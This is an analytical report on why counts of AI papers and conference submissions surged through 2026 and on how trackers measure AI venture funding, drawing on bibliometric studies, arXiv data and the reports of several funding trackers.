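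A constant chance of acceptance is a simplification, since strong papers do better than weak ones, but luck plays a large part. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same sample of papers. Each time, the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted, as Arbuzov and colleagues recount. Researchers whose paper is rejected therefore have good reason to submit it again.

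Resubmission raises the number of submissions but has little effect on their growth rate, as long as authors' habits stay the same. If papers are always submitted an average of 2.3 times each, a 40% rise in submissions means a 40% rise in papers. But submissions grow faster than papers when authors start resubmitting more often. With a 25% acceptance rate, raising the maximum number of attempts per paper from two to four would increase submissions by 56% with no increase in papers.

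Even so, resubmission from NeurIPS cannot explain the jump at ICLR. If all of the about 22,800 submissions that NeurIPS 2026 did not accept had gone to ICLR 2027, more than 37,000 of ICLR's 60,000 submissions would have come from elsewhere, nearly twice the total for ICLR 2026. Some of those could be rejected ICML papers, but ICLR 2026 could also have received papers rejected from the previous year's conferences.

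### What companies do not publish

Paper counts mostly measure academic research. Universities produced 68.1% of the 2024 AI publications with known author affiliations, government institutions 12.4% and companies 11.5%, according to Stanford HAI. The company share is higher in the countries that build most of the leading models, at about a quarter in the United States and 18% in China.

Companies write about one in nine AI papers, but they produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 on their own, while universities produced one. The research that leads directly to the most capable systems therefore comes mainly from companies.

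Companies also seem to be writing fewer of the most influential papers. They accounted for 17 of the 100 most-cited AI publications from 2021, 19 from 2022, and six from 2024. The decline is probably less steep than it looks, because Stanford HAI puts papers that companies write with universities in a separate category. This is why Google alone can have seven papers on the 2024 list while industry has six. More joint work would lower the industry figure even if company researchers wrote as many leading papers as before. The 2024 list may also change as newer papers collect citations.

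OpenAI shows more clearly that an organisation can lead in releasing notable models without leading in highly cited papers. It released 19 notable models in 2025, more than any other organisation, but is not among the 15 organisations that Stanford HAI charts as leading contributors to the most-cited papers. Google is near the top of both lists, so a leading developer can still publish influential research.

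Some companies also publish later than they used to. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former researchers, that the AI laboratory Google DeepMind was holding back some "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. A delay like this can move a paper to a later year's count but doesn't remove it. The published literature can therefore be at least half a year behind what the laboratory's researchers know.

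Some details are never published, and developers other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also keep their training code secret. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, whereas in 2020 models with public training code were about as common as models without it. A paper about a model still counts toward the total when the training code is secret.

Company secrecy has almost no effect on the paper totals. If companies had published one more paper for each of their 87 notable models, the AI Index count would have risen by about 0.03%.

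## What is driving the growth in papers?

Up to 2025, the number of AI papers grew mostly because the number of authors grew. When each paper's credit is split among its coauthors, the average author produced slightly fewer papers than in the early 2010s. The surge of 2026 may have a different cause. AI systems can now do much of the work behind a paper, though the evidence for this is stronger in mathematics than in AI.

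### More authors, or more papers each?

*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) separates growth in the number of authors from growth in output per author. It covers 2010 to 2025, using computer science preprints on arXiv, formal publications in DBLP (a computer science bibliography) and submissions to ICLR. It also looks separately at "Broad AI", a group of eight arXiv categories that includes machine learning, computer vision and robotics.

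Their main method is fractional counting, which divides each paper equally among its authors, so one author of a four-person paper gets a quarter of a paper. The credits add up to the number of papers, which means that in any year:

papers = authors × fractional output per author

An author here is anyone with at least one paper in that source in that year. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives each factor a share of the growth:

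author share = ln(authors, end / start) / ln(papers, end / start)

At ICLR, for example, submissions increased by a factor of 23.9 between the 2017 and 2025 meetings, and the number of distinct submitting authors increased by a factor of 25.0. On a log scale, growth in authors accounts for 101.4% of the growth in submissions (ln 25.0 / ln 23.9). The share exceeds 100% because submissions per author fell.

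| Source | Period | Author share | Author share, first authors only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv, Broad AI | 2010–2012 to 2023–2025 | 102.7% | 97.4% |
| ICLR submissions | 2017 to 2025 | 101.4% | |
| DBLP | 2010–2012 to 2021–2023 | 134% | 105% |
| arXiv, computer science | 2022 to 2025 | 98.9% | 91.1% |

Longer author lists raise the number of authors even if nobody does more research, so Li and colleagues repeated the calculation with all the credit for each paper going to its first author (last column). The result hardly changed. It also held after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, although output per first author then contributed a more noticeable 8.9%.

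The decomposition does not explain why there are more authors. A student who writes a first paper only because a language model made it easy adds to author growth, and so does a new doctoral student who would have written one anyway.

### Who the new authors are

About three-quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. Computer science papers on arXiv grew 12.3-fold between 2010 and 2023, while formal publications in DBLP only doubled. The number of authors in DBLP grew by about 7% a year, a rate calculated from its paper growth and author share. This is probably a better guide than arXiv's growth to how fast computer science is gaining researchers, but AI has grown faster than the rest of the field.

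Turnover among authors is also high. About 156,000 people had a computer science paper on arXiv in 2021, and more than half of them had none in 2025. The number of people with a paper still nearly doubled, to about 309,000 in 2025, and two-thirds of them had posted their first one after 2021.

These newcomers lower the average. In 2025 they produced 0.33 papers each under fractional counting, compared with 0.99 for the 68,081 people who published in both 2021 and 2025. That second group's output rose by 41% over the period, while the average for all authors stayed at about 0.5. Career stage and selection probably explain some of the increase, since the group excludes everyone who stopped publishing.

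The gains were very uneven. Li and colleagues ranked authors by their output in 2018–2020 and followed those who published in both 2021 and 2025. In the top 5% by first-author papers, mean output rose by about a third, but the median stayed at two papers a year. In the top 5% by fractional output, 56% increased their output and 43% reduced it. Gaps widened even between people with similar records, which accounts for about nine-tenths of the total increase in variance. Researchers who see a few colleagues publishing far more than before are therefore observing a real change, but it does not explain much of the growth in the total.

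### Why papers per professor doubled

Chen and colleagues appear to contradict this. They write that "per-author publication rates" in AI more than doubled over a decade, to over 4.5 papers a year, and they project at least six a year by 2030.

Their rate measures papers per professor. They divide the number of AI papers at leading conferences by the number of "effective faculty" in the CSRankings database, where a professor who works in n areas counts as 1/n of a person in each. The denominator excludes students and postdocs, who write many of these papers. A rate of 4.5 for the 21,400 papers of 2024 implies only about 4,750 effective faculty.

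Team size matters too. Whole counting gives every coauthor credit for a full paper, and it relates to fractional counting as follows:

fractional output per author = whole-count output per author / authors per paper

In arXiv computer science, the average author appeared on 1.54 papers a year in 2010–2012 and 2.36 in 2023–2025, an increase of 53%. Over the same period, the average number of authors per paper rose by 80%, from 2.64 to 4.75. If credit for each paper is divided equally among its authors, output per author fell by 15%, from 0.58 to 0.50 papers a year. Researchers have longer publication lists because they share each paper with more people.

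With invented numbers, one field can show all of these trends together:

| | Start | End | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 100 | 400 | ×4 |
| Authors per paper | 3 | 5 | +67% |
| Papers each author appears on | 1.5 | 2.5 | +67% |
| Distinct authors | 200 | 800 | ×4 |
| Fractional output per author | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Professors | 40 | 80 | ×2 |
| Papers per professor | 2.5 | 5 | ×2 |

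The number of papers per professor has doubled because each professor now works with more students and other coauthors. The number of papers per person doing the work has not changed.

Fractional output, which divides credit for each paper among its authors, is the more useful measure for judging the pace of AI because it counts every author. If fractional output per author is roughly constant, the number of papers grows roughly in proportion to the number of authors, and a forecaster learns little from that growth beyond what a good count of researchers would show.

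### Language models as writing tools

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, could raise output per author by making papers quicker to write. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in 2.1 million preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mostly social science), dated January 2018 to June 2024. They excluded core AI subjects to avoid confusing the effect of the tools with the boom in AI research, so their estimates do not apply directly to AI papers.

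Researchers built a detector of language model use by comparing the words in abstracts from before 2023 with those in versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. They used the date of each author's first flagged abstract as the date the author adopted language models. They then compared the author's output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts.

Adoption of large language models was associated with 36% more preprints on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% on arXiv and 89% on bioRxiv. Researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries posted 24% more on arXiv. This pattern is consistent with the tools helping most with writing in a second language.

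Good writing also became a worse guide to good research. Kusumegi and colleagues measured writing complexity by sentence and word length, and used publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a rough proxy for quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of a language model, but a lower chance among papers that the detector flagged. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. Reviewers have therefore lost a quick, though always imperfect, way to spot careful work, just as they have more papers to judge.

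The productivity estimates are probably too high. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, objected to dating adoption by the first flagged paper. Suppose a detector flags every paper with the same probability p, however it was written. The chance of at least one flag in a month with n papers is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which rises with n, so an author's first flag tends to come in a busy month. The month before, which serves as the baseline, has no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be quiet and makes ordinary later months look productive. If an author's papers arrive at random at a constant rate, the apparent gain is 1/(1 − p) − 1, or 25% at p = 20%.

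Renault and colleagues' replication of the original method gave an average rise equivalent to about 43%. They then flagged papers by criteria unrelated to language models. Flagging papers whose abstracts contained the word "data", "paper" or "find" gave about 45%, and flagging papers at random gave about 35%. The real detector also found a rise of about 12% in 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

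Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepted that the bias is real but argued that it is too small to explain the whole result. The size of the bias depends on how often the detector flags a paper, so they set the random flags to the detector's own rate. The rise was still about 13% larger with the detector's flags than with the random ones, or 20% larger with a stricter threshold. They also found that the output of authors whom the detector flagged in 2023 was 17% to 25% higher in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. A deliberately cautious comparison, with future adopters in the control group, gave a rise of 7%.

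A gain of 7% to 25% therefore seems more believable than 36% for the language models of 2023 and 2024. The tools may not have caused even that gain, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge, because early adopters may have been about to publish more anyway. A survey, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), cites another study that found 15% higher output among adopters in 2023 and 36% in 2024, but that study also inferred adoption from the text.

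### How much of the literature do language models write?

Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that language models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers and up to 9% in mathematics papers. Their data end in September 2024, so the estimates are already out of date. The estimates also include light editing, so they are weak evidence about whether a model did any of the research.

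The more recent figures are for peer reviews and dissertations rather than papers. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews at a major machine-learning conference in late 2025 were written entirely by AI. According to a working paper Contaldi also cites, the share of US doctoral dissertations in science and engineering with AI-generated text in the abstract rose from 1.7% in 2023 to 29% in the first five months of 2026. Dissertations differ from conference papers, but it would be surprising if the use of AI-generated text in AI papers had grown much less.

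### Does the 2026 jump have the same cause?

Li and colleagues' decomposition ends in 2025, so it cannot explain the 2026 jump in submissions. Contaldi's paper covers arXiv up to September 2026. Contaldi models the monthly number of submissions as a long-run growth trend with seasonal adjustments, then searches for dates when the growth rate changed.

The paper is an example of what may have changed. An AI agent directed by Contaldi retrieved the data, ran the statistics and wrote the first draft in less than four hours. The agent's role is also a reason to treat the paper's details with some caution until other people have checked them.

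Contaldi finds two changes since the pandemic. The first, in mid-2022, came from the expansion of AI research within computer science. The second, between December 2025 and February 2026, came mainly from other fields. In the table below, growth compares January to September with the same months a year earlier. The last column shows how far submissions from December 2025 to September 2026 were above or below the trend of the previous four years.

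| arXiv submissions | Growth, 2025 | Growth, 2026 | Difference from trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI category | 40.5% | 42.7% | −5% |
| Machine learning category | 20.0% | 25.3% | +5.5% |
| All computer science | 23.9% | 33.0% | +5.5% |
| All other fields | 10.4% | 27.6% | +17% |
| Mathematics (no computer science listing) | 6.1% | 43.6% | +27% |

Contaldi attributes the second change to AI models released in late 2025 that can work on long tasks with little supervision. Contaldi's evidence is the timing and the pattern of growth, which was fastest in fields where researchers can do all their work at a desk. Growth rose from 4% to 22% in theoretical high-energy physics and fell from 14% to 11% in experimental high-energy physics, which needs data from particle detectors. This is suggestive, but some other change affecting the same fields in early 2026 would produce a similar pattern.

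Earlier chatbots had no visible effect on these totals. Outside computer science, arXiv submissions grew by 8.1% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, close to the site's historical rate. Chatbots could still have raised productivity modestly, since the total would rise by less than 2% if a tenth of authors increased their output by 17%.

Mathematics submissions doubled from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026, while the number of distinct authors rose from 8,267 to 13,536. More authors account for 67% of the growth in submissions and higher fractional output per author for the other 33%. Higher output per author accounted for about 1% of the earlier growth in computer science, between 2022 and 2025. The number of single-author mathematics papers rose by a factor of 2.7. Two months are a narrow basis for comparison, but mathematicians now seem to be producing more papers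 each, with fewer coauthors.

Growth in the AI category, by contrast, was already very fast before 2026 and stayed at about the same rate. At about 40% a year, the number of papers roughly doubles in two years, which is far less than the sixfold rise in arXiv's announcement. Contaldi counts every paper that lists the AI category, even if its main category is different. The sixfold figure may count only papers whose main category is AI, which could explain part of the gap.

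The expected tripling of ICLR submissions is therefore hard to interpret as a tripling of AI research, because some of the extra work should have appeared on arXiv by September. More researchers may be submitting work that they would once have held back, resubmitting rejected papers, or using AI agents to produce papers they do not post as preprints. Nobody has yet published a breakdown by author for ICLR 2027 like the one Li and colleagues made for earlier years, so the cause remains uncertain.

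### What acceptance says about quality

The NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021, in which two committees judged the same papers, suggest that peer review is a weak check. Accepted papers may therefore be little safer than submissions as an indicator.

The committees' lists of accepted papers overlapped by 50% in 2014 and 49% in 2021, according to Arbuzov and colleagues. At an acceptance rate of 25%, random picks would overlap by about 25%, so the committees agreed more than they would by chance, but not by a wide margin. For 166 papers in the 2014 sample, the committees' average scores correlated at 0.55. In 2021 each committee chose between 25 and 29 papers for special presentation, and they agreed on three.

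Arbuzov and colleagues built a simulation that reproduces this level of disagreement. In it, a paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% gets in 74% of the time, and one between the top 10% and the top 25% gets in 51% of the time. About one in ten accepted papers comes from the bottom half. "Quality" in the simulation means whatever reviewers tend to agree on, including any fashion they all share.

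NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of its submissions each year, so if submissions double, accepted papers roughly double, even if the average paper gets worse. Growth in accepted papers is therefore poor evidence that the amount of good research has grown.

### How the new limits change the counts

Conferences and arXiv have responded to the surge by limiting who may submit and how often. These limits will distort paper counts from late 2026.

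For 2027, ICLR allows each author at most 20 submissions and CVPR allows 25. These caps affect almost nobody, since fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors exceeded 20 in the previous round. ICLR also limits papers on which no author qualifies to review for the conference. Such papers made up about a fifth of its 2026 submissions. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, an author who has never published at a major venue may submit only one such paper, but Li and colleagues say the limit applies to every author.

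In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, this rule blocks only 3.6% of papers, but the newest authors lead 76% of those. Since new authors have supplied most of the growth in paper counts, the rule could slow that growth more than its small initial effect suggests. It also gives newcomers a reason to add a qualified reviewer as a coauthor, which would lengthen author lists without adding research.

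ArXiv has introduced several restrictions:

- In computer science, review articles and position papers must pass peer review before arXiv will post them, as The Decoder reports.
- Since January 2026, authors need both an institutional email address and an earlier arXiv paper in the same field to post without a personal endorsement.
- Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model, such as citations of papers that do not exist, risk a one-year suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026).
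- Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit at most two new papers a month, and rejected papers count towards the limit.

The monthly limit has had little visible effect so far. By 23 October, arXiv had received 31,672 submissions that month, already 14% more than in all of October 2025. One reason may be that most papers have no prolific author. According to Contaldi's figures for mathematics, only 23.5% of papers in September 2026 had an author who appeared on three or more that month, and the limit cannot have affected the rest. The limit applies to the person who submits, so a group can also divide its submissions among its members.

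arXiv's monthly limit could still change the timing of papers, because an author with four papers ready in October must hold two until November unless a coauthor submits them. The rule on review articles keeps some papers out of the count altogether. The number of computer science preprints could therefore fall in 2027 even if researchers were as busy as before. The monthly limit should affect the number of distinct authors on arXiv less than the number of papers, so the author count is a better series to follow across October 2026, though at ICLR the new-author rule affects both counts.

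## How much venture money goes into AI?

Investors put between $159 billion and $187 billion of venture funding into private companies worldwide from July to September 2026, and more than half went to AI companies. The range is wide because trackers of venture funding disagree about which deals count and which quarter a deal belongs to. They also revise their totals for months afterwards.

### One quarter, three totals

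The database company Crunchbase has the lowest total for the quarter, at $159 billion (National Law Review, 2026). The accounting firm KPMG (2026) counted $170.9 billion. The research company CB Insights counted $187.2 billion, according to the Russian news report *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (Kommersant, 2026).

| Tracker | January–March | April–June | July–September | Nine months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
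| Crunchbase | about $308bn | about $212bn | $159bn | $679bn |
| KPMG | $332.9bn | $227.4bn | $170.9bn | $728.3bn |
| CB Insights | about $291bn | about $220bn | $187.2bn | $698.3bn |

The approximate figures are calculated from the nine-month totals and from the quarterly falls that International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) and Kommersant report. KPMG's figures for the first two quarters are from its *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), and its nine-month total is from newmoney's *KPMG* (2026), a Greek news report. CB Insights has the highest total for the third quarter, but KPMG has the highest for the nine months.

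Two rounds, $10 billion for OpenAI and $5 billion for the AI laboratory Safe Superintelligence, could explain nearly all of the $16.3 billion third-quarter gap between CB Insights and KPMG. CB Insights lists both among its largest rounds, along with $5 billion for the software company Databricks. KPMG's two largest were Databricks and the data centre company Crusoe, at $3.9 billion, according to 聯合新聞網's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. KPMG therefore left out the OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence rounds or put them in another quarter. Crunchbase includes the Safe Superintelligence round but not the OpenAI one.

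The trackers also record different amounts for the same company. KPMG's first-quarter total includes $20 billion for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to AltAssets' *AI megadeals helped global VC investment surge to record $330.9bn in Q1* (2026). CB Insights' *State of Venture Q1 2026* (2026) lists $7.5 billion. CB Insights excludes all debt except convertible notes and counts only money a company has received. Those rules would explain the difference if xAI borrowed part of the $20 billion or was still waiting for it.

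CB Insights also counts almost any purchase of new shares in a private company, so its largest European rounds of the third quarter include $2.2 billion for Liverpool Football Club.

### How the totals change later

Growth rates depend on whether both years' figures were compiled equally soon after the quarter ended. Chauhan, in *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows*, reported Crunchbase's first count for the third quarter of 2025 as $97 billion. Crunchbase has since added deals, raising the figure to $104 billion. The third quarter of 2026 was up 53% on the revised figure and 64% on the first count. The 64% figure is probably the fairer comparison, since the 2026 figure is also a first count.

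| Count | First figure | Later figure | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crunchbase, third quarter of 2025 | $97bn | $104bn | +7% |
| KPMG, third quarter of 2025 | $120.7bn | $125.6bn | +4% |
| KPMG, fourth quarter of 2025 | $138.1bn | $128.6bn | −7% |
| KPMG, first quarter of 2026 | $330.9bn | $332.9bn | +1% |
| CB Insights, AI only, first half of 2025 | $116.1bn | $92.5bn | −20% |
| CB Insights, AI only, first quarter of 2026 | $226.2bn | $237.6bn | +5% |

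KPMG's 2025 figures come from KPMG (2025), InVenture's *Global Venture Capital Investment Peaks in 2025* and KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026). The first CB Insights figure, for 2025, comes from freewritings.law (2025), and the later one, for 2026, comes from CB Insights' *AIming high* (2026).

Revisions can lower funding totals as well as raise them. The largest revision here cut CB Insights' AI figure for the first half of 2025 by 20%. The first-quarter figure fell from $68.8 billion to $41.4 billion, while the second-quarter figure rose from $47.3 billion to $51.1 billion. CB Insights counts each instalment of a round in the quarter when the money arrives, so moving most of one very large round to later quarters would produce a first-quarter cut of about this size.

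Later revisions change deal counts much more than dollar totals, because small deals take the longest to become known. KPMG's deal count for the third quarter of 2025 rose 24% within one quarter, from 7,579 to 9,434, while its dollar total rose 4%.

Late reports of deals cast doubt on the common claim that investors are making far fewer deals in 2026. In April, CB Insights counted about 6,600 deals in the first quarter, the fewest since 2016. Its October figures imply about 8,600 for the same quarter, 30% more. In October it also reported 6,900 third-quarter deals, down 23% from a year earlier. If that count also rises by 30%, it will reach about 9,000, and the fall will disappear. This is only a rough correction, because some of the first-quarter revision may come from wider coverage rather than late reports. But according to Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity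 seed funding deals* (2026), the investment firm DataTribe used another tracker's data and found that the number of US deals has risen each year since 2024.

### AI's part of the total

AI companies raised $495.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to CB Insights. That is 2.8 times as much as a year earlier and 71% of all venture funding. The number of deals fell 21.4% from a year earlier to about 8,200, though deals reported late will probably make that drop smaller.

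OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic raised $95 billion, together 46% of the total. Most of this money came in a few rounds. OpenAI raised $122 billion in February, and Anthropic raised $30 billion in February and $65 billion across three rounds in the second quarter.

CB Insights' April edition gives a consistent series back to 2022. The table adds up its quarterly figures.

| Year | AI funding | AI share of all venture funding | AI deals | Funding outside AI |
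| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $81.1bn | 16% | 6,466 | $436.9bn |
| 2023 | $67.3bn | 21% | 6,487 | $255.0bn |
| 2024 | $124.3bn | 36% | 7,439 | $218.5bn |
| 2025 | $217.4bn | 46% | 8,170 | $252.8bn |

AI funding grew by 39% a year between 2022 and 2025, doubling about every two years. The number of AI deals grew by only 8% a year, close to the growth rate of AI publications. AI's share of venture funding rose in 2023 even though AI funding fell that year, but only because funding for everything else fell faster after the venture peak of 2021.

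The $495.5 billion for 2026 does not belong in the same table, because CB Insights seems to have widened its definition of an AI company after April. Its April edition lists 6,094 AI deals worth $145.9 billion for the first nine months of 2025. The growth rates it published in October imply about 10,400 deals worth $177 billion for the same months. Its count of AI unicorns, private companies worth at least $1 billion, also rose from 390 in April to 671 in July, although only 37 companies became unicorns in the second quarter. Dividing the October figure for 2026 by the April figure for 2025 would give growth of 3.4 times instead of 2.8.

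### Growth without the largest rounds

OpenAI and Anthropic account for much, but not all, of the growth in 2026. Without them, AI companies raised $268.5 billion in nine months. That is 1.5 times the total for all AI companies in the same months of 2025, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Excluding the $13 billion that Anthropic raised in the third quarter of 2025 raises the multiple to 1.6. A like-for-like comparison would also exclude OpenAI's 2025 funding, and each $10 billion excluded would add about 0.1 to the multiple.

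The range for all-sector funding has a clearer upper limit. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, funding rose by between 35% and 85% from the first nine months of 2025 to the same months of 2026, compared with a doubling when they are included. The 2026 total without the two companies was $471.3 billion. The 35% figure compares this with the 2025 total of about $349 billion, which still includes them. The 85% figure first subtracts from the 2025 total the $94.5 billion raised by companies worth $10 billion or more, according to CB Insights' *Venturing out* (2025). This subtracts too much, because that group includes other companies as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

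The growth disappears when megadeals, which are rounds of $100 million or more, are excluded. According to CB Insights, smaller rounds raised between $38 billion and $43 billion in every quarter from the start of 2024 to early 2026, while total quarterly funding rose from $84 billion to $286 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, smaller rounds raised $38.0 billion, compared with $41.0 billion a year earlier. Deals reported late will probably close that gap, but they are unlikely to produce a large increase.

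The growth beyond OpenAI and Anthropic came from other megadeals (rounds of at least $100 million). CB Insights counted 299 in the third quarter of 2026, up from 200 a year before, and their average size rose from $393 million to $499 million. Some of the increase came from ordinary rounds growing past $100 million. Funding in US rounds from seed (a start-up's first outside money) to Series E (usually its sixth round) nearly doubled in the first nine months of 2026, to $187.25 billion, according to DataTribe. That total excludes rounds after Series E, such as Anthropic's Series G, but includes a dozen rounds of over $1 billion in the third quarter alone.

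A few deals can therefore decide whether a quarter looks like a boom or a slump:

- OpenAI's round was 43% of worldwide funding in the first quarter of 2026.
- In the United States, the five largest deals made up 73.2% of the $267.2 billion that PitchBook (2026), another tracker, recorded in that quarter.
- Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture money in the first half of the year, as Dina (2026), in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*, reports.
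- Ten deals brought in $105 billion of the $227.4 billion that KPMG (2026) counted in the second quarter.

Concentration eased in the third quarter, when Crunchbase attributed about a third of all funding to 27 companies that raised $1 billion or more.

Total venture funding fell by 15% to 25% from the second quarter to the third, depending on the tracker. The absence of another round like Anthropic's $50 billion would explain most of that decline, so the decline is weak evidence about whether investors were losing interest in AI.

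### Which companies count as AI

Estimates of AI's share of venture funding run from 45% to 83%, depending on the tracker, the country and the period.

| Count | Period | AI share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crunchbase, worldwide | Third quarter of 2025 | 46%, later 50% |
| CB Insights, worldwide (April edition) | Third quarter of 2025 | 45% |
| PitchBook-NVCA, United States | Third quarter of 2025 | 64% |
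| Crunchbase, worldwide | Third quarter of 2026 | 64% |
| CB Insights, worldwide | Third quarter of 2026 | 55% |
| CB Insights, worldwide | Nine months of 2026 | 71% |
| Unnamed tracker, United States | Nine months of 2026 | 82.7% |

The two US figures come from SiliconANGLE's *AI delivers record share of venture deal value in third quarter* (2025) and a newsletter, Dominguez's *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (2026). Location probably explains much of the gap between these figures and the worldwide shares. CB Insights, using the same definition for each region, put the AI share for the first quarter of 2026 at 87% in the United States, 48% in Europe and 37% in Asia. News reports often quote US and worldwide shares as if they were competing estimates of the same thing.

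The trackers also sort companies differently. Crunchbase and CB Insights counted almost the same amount of AI funding in the third quarter of 2026, $102 billion and $103.3 billion, but CB Insights reports a lower AI share because its total for all sectors is larger.

The lists of large rounds give some idea of what CB Insights counts as AI. Its ten largest AI rounds of the first quarter include Waymo, which runs robotaxis, Saronic, which builds uncrewed military ships, and Nscale, which operates data centres. They do not include DayOne, another data centre company, which raised more than Nscale. A definition that includes robotaxis and military ships covers a lot of spending that has little to do with improving general-purpose AI systems.

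A narrower definition gives a much smaller number. Struta (2025), writing for S&P Global, counted $73.6 billion for generative AI companies (those whose systems produce text, images or other content) in the first nine months of 2025. For all AI companies in the same months, CB Insights' figures are $145.9 billion under the April definition and about $177 billion under the later one. The generative AI figure is probably the closest of the three to funding for frontier models, the most capable general systems, although it includes companies that only build applications on them.

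### What the totals mix together

Trackers count the whole of a funding round when it closes, but a company may spend the money over several years. If OpenAI spends its $122 billion over three years, it will spend an average of about $10 billion a quarter. The trackers show all $122 billion in one quarter and none afterwards, so a jump in funding overstates the increase in AI companies' spending.

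Funding totals may also include money that investors have promised but not yet paid. Under CB Insights' rules, if a company secures $20 million on condition that it reaches certain milestones, and receives $8 million at first, only the $8 million counts. Yet CB Insights recorded all of OpenAI's $122 billion on 27 February. If some of that money was due later or depended on conditions, the record first-quarter total included commitments as well as payments.

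Some investors also sell to the companies they invest in. The chip maker Nvidia invested in four of the ten largest AI rounds that CB Insights lists for the first quarter, including OpenAI's. Those four rounds were worth $132.3 billion, or 58% of all AI funding in the quarter. Amazon, which rents out computing power, also invested in OpenAI. CB Insights does not list how much each investor contributed. *Global VC Hits $120 Billion Amid AI Boom and Record Exit Surge* (2025) reports KPMG's figure of $58.6 billion for corporate investors' participation in the third quarter of 2025, but that figure covers companies of all kinds and may include the full value of the rounds those investors joined.

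Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends $8 billion of it on the maker's chips. Venture funding rises by $10 billion, but the chip maker's net outlay is only $2 billion plus the cost of making the chips. The AI company has $8 billion worth of chips for research, so the deal is still an input to AI progress. It is weaker evidence that investors expect AI companies to succeed, because the chip maker gains a sale as well as a stake.

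Inflation makes funding records easier to break. KPMG's highest yearly total is $750.9 billion, from 2021, and the 2026 total was $22.6 billion short of that at the end of September. If we assume, for illustration, that prices have risen by 20% since 2021, that year's total is worth about $901 billion in today's money. The 2026 total was about $173 billion short of that figure, which is slightly more than KPMG counted in the third quarter.

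The totals also miss deals of undisclosed size. CB Insights reports an average deal of $49.8 million for the first nine months of 2026, but its total divided by its number of deals is about $30 million. This difference would arise if about 40% of the deals counted had no known value. Most of these undisclosed deals are probably small.

### Where the money goes

Private companies in the United States do not generally have to publish their accounts, so there is little direct evidence of how AI laboratories divide their money between computing, staff and sales. But their headcounts are too small for salaries to be the main use. CB Insights lists 4,420 employees at Anthropic in February 2026, when the company raised $30 billion, or $6.8 million per employee. Even at $1 million per person per year, that round would have paid the entire staff for nearly seven years. Anthropic raised another $65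 billion within a few months.

The ratio is higher still at some young companies. The robotics company Skild AI had 55 employees when it raised $1.4 billion, World Labs had 48 when it raised $1 billion, and humans& had 20 when it raised $480 million. Each raised more than $20 million per employee. They may plan to hire quickly, but they would need to grow many times over before salaries used up that much money.

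Computing is the most likely main use of the money. Some of that computing is a research input because it goes into developing new models, while the rest runs existing models for customers. No tracker separates the two, but Crunchbase's figures show money moving towards physical assets more generally. The aerospace, robotics, data centre, semiconductor and energy sectors each raised $10 billion or more in the third quarter of 2026.

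Venture funding is a poor measure of the number of AI researchers. AI funding grew by 39% a year from 2022 to 2025, while conference attendance since the pandemic suggests that the research community grew by 10% to 18% a year.

### Venture funding and capital expenditure

Venture funding does not include capital expenditure by listed companies, which pay for a large part of the world's AI computing. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fund it mainly from their own revenue and borrowing. Their spending appears in venture trackers only when they buy shares in a private company.

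Stanford HAI estimates that AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which amounts to a 36-fold increase in three years. Yearly venture funding for AI grew only 2.7-fold between 2022 and 2025. Falling computing prices explain part of the gap, and AI companies may be spending a larger share of their money on computing. Even so, venture funding probably didn't pay for most of the increase in capacity, so capital expenditure is a better place to start when estimating how much computing the field is buying.

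Adding venture funding to capital expenditure would count some money twice. For example, a cloud company can invest in an AI laboratory that uses the money to rent computing from it, and then spend that rent on a new data centre. The same money would be counted first as venture funding and later as capital expenditure.

Companies also drop out of the venture totals when they go public or become part of a listed company. The rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in the first quarter of 2026, then went public in the second at a valuation of $1.78 trillion. CB Insights excludes listed companies, so its count omits any money SpaceX now raises or spends on xAI's models. If OpenAI and Anthropic had been listed from the start of 2026, the nine-month AI total would have been 46% lower, even if they had raised the same amount. A fall in venture funding for that reason would not justify a longer AI timeline.

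### The fourth quarter so far

The trackers have not yet published worldwide totals for the fourth quarter of 2026, but monthly figures are available for Europe. Tech.eu's *European tech funding nearly doubles to €11.9B in November* (2026) reports €6 billion in October and €11.9 billion in November. The British company Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in a single round, about 38% of the November total. Without that round, funding would have risen by about 23% from October to November instead of 98%.

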